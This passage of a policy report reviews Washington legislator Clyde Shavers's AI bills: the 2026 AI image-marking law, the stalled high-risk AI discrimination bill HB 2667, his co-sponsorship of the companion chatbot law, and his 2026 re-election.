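The duty applies only "to the extent commercially and technically reasonable," and only to images, audio and video, so an AI-written news story needs no marker. The law exempts sales of AI systems between businesses, services that offer only video games or interactive experiences (a category that includes online shopping), and systems used only for upscaling, noise reduction or compression. Companies do not have to reveal trade secrets.

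Only the attorney general can sue a company under the law. A violation counts as an unfair or deceptive practice under the Consumer Protection Act. The final text omits the Senate committee's limit of $100,000 per company and sets no other amount.

### The arguments over House Bill 1170

Technology groups argued from the first hearing that the bill depended on technology that did not exist, because nobody had a watermark that could not be removed. Supporters replied that the largest companies were already marking their content. Kemp (2025), in *State of Washington Looks to Make AI More Transparent*, cited Google's SynthID watermark as evidence that the bill was workable. Jaisimha pointed to a standard developed by an industry coalition that included Adobe, Microsoft and OpenAI. The final text largely addresses the industry's objection, since it requires only reasonable methods and names the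 coalition's standard as one way to comply.

Opponents also warned that markers would give people a false sense of security. The bill reports contain no direct answer from supporters, although witnesses who took neither side testified that a free tool could reduce the risk of misinformation. The warning still applies to the enacted law. A marker is good evidence that AI made or changed a picture, but a picture without one could be a real photograph, an AI picture whose marker someone removed, or the output of a system too small for the law to cover.

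John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and other opponents objected on free-speech grounds. They argued that people have a right not to speak, and that the bill would put the government's message inside a user's own expression. Supporters answered that the bill required a truthful disclosure and did not restrict what anyone could create. The Senate reduced the problem by cutting the list of details that each file had to contain, but the problem remains because the law gives the woman in Mount Vernon no right to refuse the marker.

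The data required by the bill can connect a fake video to the system that made it, but does not have to identify the person responsible. One supporter therefore overstated the bill's effect by telling the Senate that it would stop bad actors from hiding behind "anonymity of algorithms."

The business groups had objected that the 2025 bill let private individuals sue without showing a specific harm, and the 2026 bill removed that right. The attorney general's office said the change would increase its enforcement costs unless legislators restored its investigative tools, and the Senate then brought enforcement under the Consumer Protection Act. The groups did not regain the 45-day period for fixing violations.

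Supporters also argued that the bill was consistent with California's law. Consumer Reports' *House Bill 1170* (2026), a letter from the consumer group to the House technology committee, said the bill would create no new obligations for companies that operate nationally. Opponents answered that California was still revising its law, and the timetable there had indeed slipped. Shavers had told the task force that SB 942 would take effect in January 2026, but AI Law Tracker's *Know Your AI Compliance Status* gives the date as August 2. Washington's final law requires less than the California model did, so a company that met California's rules should have little trouble complying. It does not require the free detection tool or the visible label that Shavers first proposed.

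## High-risk AI, companion chatbots and re-election in 2026

While House Bill 1170 was moving toward the House floor, Shavers returned to algorithmic discrimination, the subject of his failed 2024 bill. On January 26, 2026, two weeks into a 60-day session, he introduced House Bill 2667 with Republican Stephanie Barnard and Democrat Natasha Hill. It was milder than the 2024 bill in most respects and never got a hearing.

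### What House Bill 2667 covered

The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2667* (2026) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those designed to make consequential decisions or be a substantial factor in them. The bill defined these as decisions that significantly affect a Washington resident's access to education, employment, lending, health care, housing, insurance, legal services, essential government services, or parole and similar forms of release.

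Colorado's 2024 law also uses the phrase "substantial factor," but Shavers's bill defined it narrowly. A system met the definition only if the company using it gave it more weight than any other factor. Suppose an employer bases 40 percent of a hiring decision on an interview, 35 percent on a software score and 25 percent on references. The software score could easily keep someone from getting the job, but the bill would not have applied because the interview counted for more, so an employer could have avoided the bill by adjusting its weights.

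Some of the exemptions were also broad. One covered systems that did a "preparatory task" for an assessment, and an employer might have argued that sorting applications was only preparation for a manager's decision. Another covered chatbots whose terms of use prohibited unlawful content, so the bill probably would not have applied to a manager who asked a general-purpose chatbot to pick a candidate. The bill also left out spreadsheets, search engines, antifraud software and systems approved by federal agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration.

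The rules applied to any "person doing business in this state," so government agencies probably had no duties under them. If so, the entries for parole and government services would have had little effect unless an agency had a private contractor make the decision.

### What companies would have had to do

All the duties for high-risk systems fell on deployers, the companies that use them. The bill defined "developer" but gave developers nothing to do. An employer that bought a program for ranking job applicants would have had to:

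- tell each applicant, before making the decision, that it was using the program, what the program was for, how it worked in plain language and how to contact the employer;
- use "industry-standard means" to protect applicants from foreseeable risks of discrimination;
- run a risk management program based on a recognized framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology;
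- write an impact assessment covering the program's purpose, data, outputs, known limitations and risks of discrimination, and write another after any deliberate change that materially increased those risks;
- check every year that the program was not discriminating, and report any discrimination it found to the attorney general within 90 days.

The duty to notify applicants would have started on July 1, 2026, and the other duties a year later. Under certain conditions, employers with fewer than 50 full-time workers would have been exempt from the impact assessments and yearly checks, but not from notifying applicants.

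Leaving out developers weakened the assessments because the employer only had to include what it knew or could reasonably find out, and the software company had no duty to tell it anything. The 2024 bill would have imposed that duty. In its December 2025 report, the Washington State Artificial Intelligence Task Force also recommended that both developers and deployers of high-risk systems publish their risk management practices, which House Bill 2667 did not require of either.

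The bill would have required an employer that discovered discrimination to tell the attorney general, but not the applicants it had rejected. It did not expressly require the employer to stop using the program.

Only the attorney general could have enforced the bill, through the Consumer Protection Act. An employer that followed the rules would have had a presumption in its favor, which the attorney general could have tried to rebut. The attorney general would have had to give 45 days' notice before suing, but a company would have had 60 days to fix a first violation, so a lawsuit could have begun before that period ended.

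### Comparison with the 2024 bill

The table compares House Bill 2667 with the Washington State Legislature's text of House Bill 1951.

| | House Bill 1951 (2024) | House Bill 2667 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who had duties | Developers and deployers, including government agencies | Deployers doing business in Washington |
| Role of the AI system | Makes the decision or is a "controlling factor," which the bill did not define | Makes the decision or outweighs every other factor |
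| Type of discrimination | "Unjustified" differences in treatment or impact | "Unlawful" differences in impact |
| Use of a discriminatory tool | Banned | Not banned outright |
| Notice to the person affected | None | Before each decision |
| Impact assessment | Every year | At deployment and after riskier changes |
| Who could sue | Attorney general; injured people could sue over the ban | Attorney general |
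| Time to fix a violation | 45 days | 60 days, for a first violation only |

The 2026 bill also dropped several kinds of decisions, including those about voting, utilities and child protective services. It covered access to employment but no longer listed pay, promotion or the automatic assignment of tasks.

The notice was the main improvement. It met half of Scherer's objection that the 2024 bill offered neither notice nor an explanation. A rejected applicant would have known that software had played a part in the decision, which could have helped her bring a claim under the state's existing discrimination law. She still would not have learned why the program ranked her low, and unlike Colorado's law, the bill gave her no right to correct wrong data or appeal.

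### Why it went nowhere

The bill's only recorded action is its referral to the House technology committee on the day Shavers introduced it, according to FastDemocracy's *HB 2667*. The bill expired when the biennium ended.

The committee's chair, Cindy Ryu, had already filed a bill on the subject in December, the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2157* (2026), with Shavers among her 18 co-sponsors. All 19 sponsors were Democrats. The bill covered both the development and the use of high-risk AI. It reached the Rules Committee, which moved it on February 19 to the "X" file, its list of bills that will not advance, according to LegiScan's *WA HB2157*. A similar Senate bill had already died at the deadline for fiscal committees, according to PIA Washington.

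Shavers may have meant House Bill 2667 as a compromise in case Ryu's bill failed. It had a Republican co-sponsor and placed no requirements on software developers, and its opening section included a presumption that companies following the rules were acting in good faith. But he introduced it late, when the committee was already advancing its chair's bill and had little reason to take up a second one.

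Another part of the bill would have extended the task force by a year and created an advisory group of labor, business and academic members to write principles for AI in the workplace. The group would have delivered its final report in March 2027.

The other part required government agencies to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system. About a month later, the Senate added essentially the same requirement to House Bill 1170, and it became law as part of that bill. The Senate may have taken it from House Bill 2667, or both bills may have drawn on the same earlier draft.

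### His part in the companion chatbot law

Shavers co-sponsored House Bill 2225, which became Washington's 2026 law on companion chatbots (AI systems designed to keep up a personal, human-like relationship with their users). Democrat Lisa Callan, the prime sponsor, introduced the bill at Governor Ferguson's request. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists Shavers 25th among the 31 sponsors.

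Shavers voted for the bill both times it came before the full House, according to the roll calls in FastDemocracy's *HB 2225*. It passed 69 to 28 on February 17, and the House accepted the Senate's changes 74 to 21 on March 11. Callan and the governor's office wrote the bill, and the floor amendments came from Callan, Barnard and two senators.

From January 1, 2027, companies that offer companion chatbots must tell users the chatbot is not human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. If a company knows a user is under 18, or aims the chatbot at minors, it must repeat the notice every hour and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content and manipulation, such as imitating a romance, making a child feel guilty for leaving or encouraging them to keep secrets from parents. For users of any age, the company must have a way to detect signs of suicidal thoughts,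 self-harm or eating disorders and refer people to crisis services. It must also publish its procedures and the number of referrals it made in the previous year.

The law does not require companies to check users' ages, so a 14-year-old who claims to be an adult on a general service may get only the protections for adults. The definition of a companion chatbot is broad, though, and could include general-purpose assistants that remember earlier conversations and respond in a human-like way.

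People harmed by a violation of the companion chatbot law can sue under the Consumer Protection Act, as Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) notes. House Bill 1170 does not allow such suits. Shavers co-sponsored the chatbot bill, which had stronger enforcement than his own 2026 bills.

### His wider views on AI

Shavers has talked most about immediate harms: discrimination, deceptive images and, as he told the South Whidbey Record (2024), AI-made child sexual abuse material.

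The education provisions in Shavers's 2024 and 2026 bills dealt with decisions about students. The 2024 bill would have covered software that detects cheating or helps decide admissions and financial aid, and the 2026 bill covered access to education more generally. Shavers has described students using ChatGPT, but neither bill set rules for how students or teachers could use chatbots.

His approach to jobs has been similar. He has warned about biased hiring software, and the advisory group in House Bill 2667 was supposed to help employers adopt AI in a way that "centers workers." These proposals addressed how employers use AI on employees and job applicants, but not what the state should do if AI replaces large numbers of workers.

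Shavers has consistently paired regulation with support for the technology industry. The opening section of House Bill 2667 described Washington as a leader in technology and stated that clear rules based on national standards would give developers certainty. In 2024, he had also said he did not want to hold back local AI companies. This position helps explain why his bills borrowed from California's laws and federal frameworks instead of creating new requirements.

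Shavers does not appear to have spoken publicly about catastrophic risks from AI or about alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably act as people intend.

AI has also remained a small part of his public work. One of 15 headlines on his Washington House Democrats news page from March 2025 to spring 2026 mentioned it, and most of the others were about veterans, schools, town halls and the cost of living. In that period he got laws passed on veterans' services, permits for fusion energy projects and maritime career training in high schools. The House also unanimously passed his bill to make it easier for children in military families to change schools. His recap of the 2026 session for Washington House Democrats opened with housing, groceries, gas and monthly bills, although the governor had just signed Shavers's first AI law.

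### The 2026 election

Shavers had one opponent in 2026, Republican Robert "Chili" Hicks, so both were certain to advance from the August 4 primary. Shavers won it by 58.1 to 41.8 percent. Stensland (2026), in *Primary leaves several races unsettled in Whidbey races*, noted that a primary with only two candidates is effectively an early gauge of support. By that measure, Shavers's support had grown from 52.3 percent in August 2024, when he faced two Republicans.

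National Democrats still treated the seat as one they could lose. In September, the Democratic Legislative Campaign Committee, which supports the party's state legislative candidates, named Shavers as one of three Washington House Democrats it wanted to protect. Kamala Harris had carried the 10th District by 8.6 percentage points in 2024, while Shavers won by 6.6 points, according to the Washington Secretary of State's results. A modest swing toward Republicans could have put him in danger.

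Shavers won re-election on November 3, 2026, and Dave Paul kept the district's other House seat. Counties were due to certify their results on November 24 and the secretary of state on December 3, according to Whatcom News' *Day 2 updates for 2025 General Election Whatcom County and statewide results* (2026), which covers the 2026 vote despite the year in its headline.

Democrats gained ten House seats across the state, increasing their majority from 59–39 to 69–29. The new majority was their largest since 1948 and gave them more than two-thirds of the chamber for the first time since 1958.

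### The 2027 session

The new Legislature meets on January 11, 2027. As of early December 2026, Shavers did not appear to have announced any AI bills for the session, but this is weak evidence about his plans. He filed his 2024 bill in mid-December and his 2025 bills only a week before that year's session began, and election-year rules had restricted his official communications, including emails to constituents.

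Shavers would have to introduce new bills to revive House Bill 1168 or House Bill 2667. The larger majority may not help much, because neither bill reached a floor vote.

The departure of Ryu, his closest ally on these bills, may matter more. She won a Senate seat, so the House technology committee will need a new chair, who will decide which AI bills get hearings. Ryu could still help Shavers in the Senate, where legislators removed most of House Bill 1170's original requirements.
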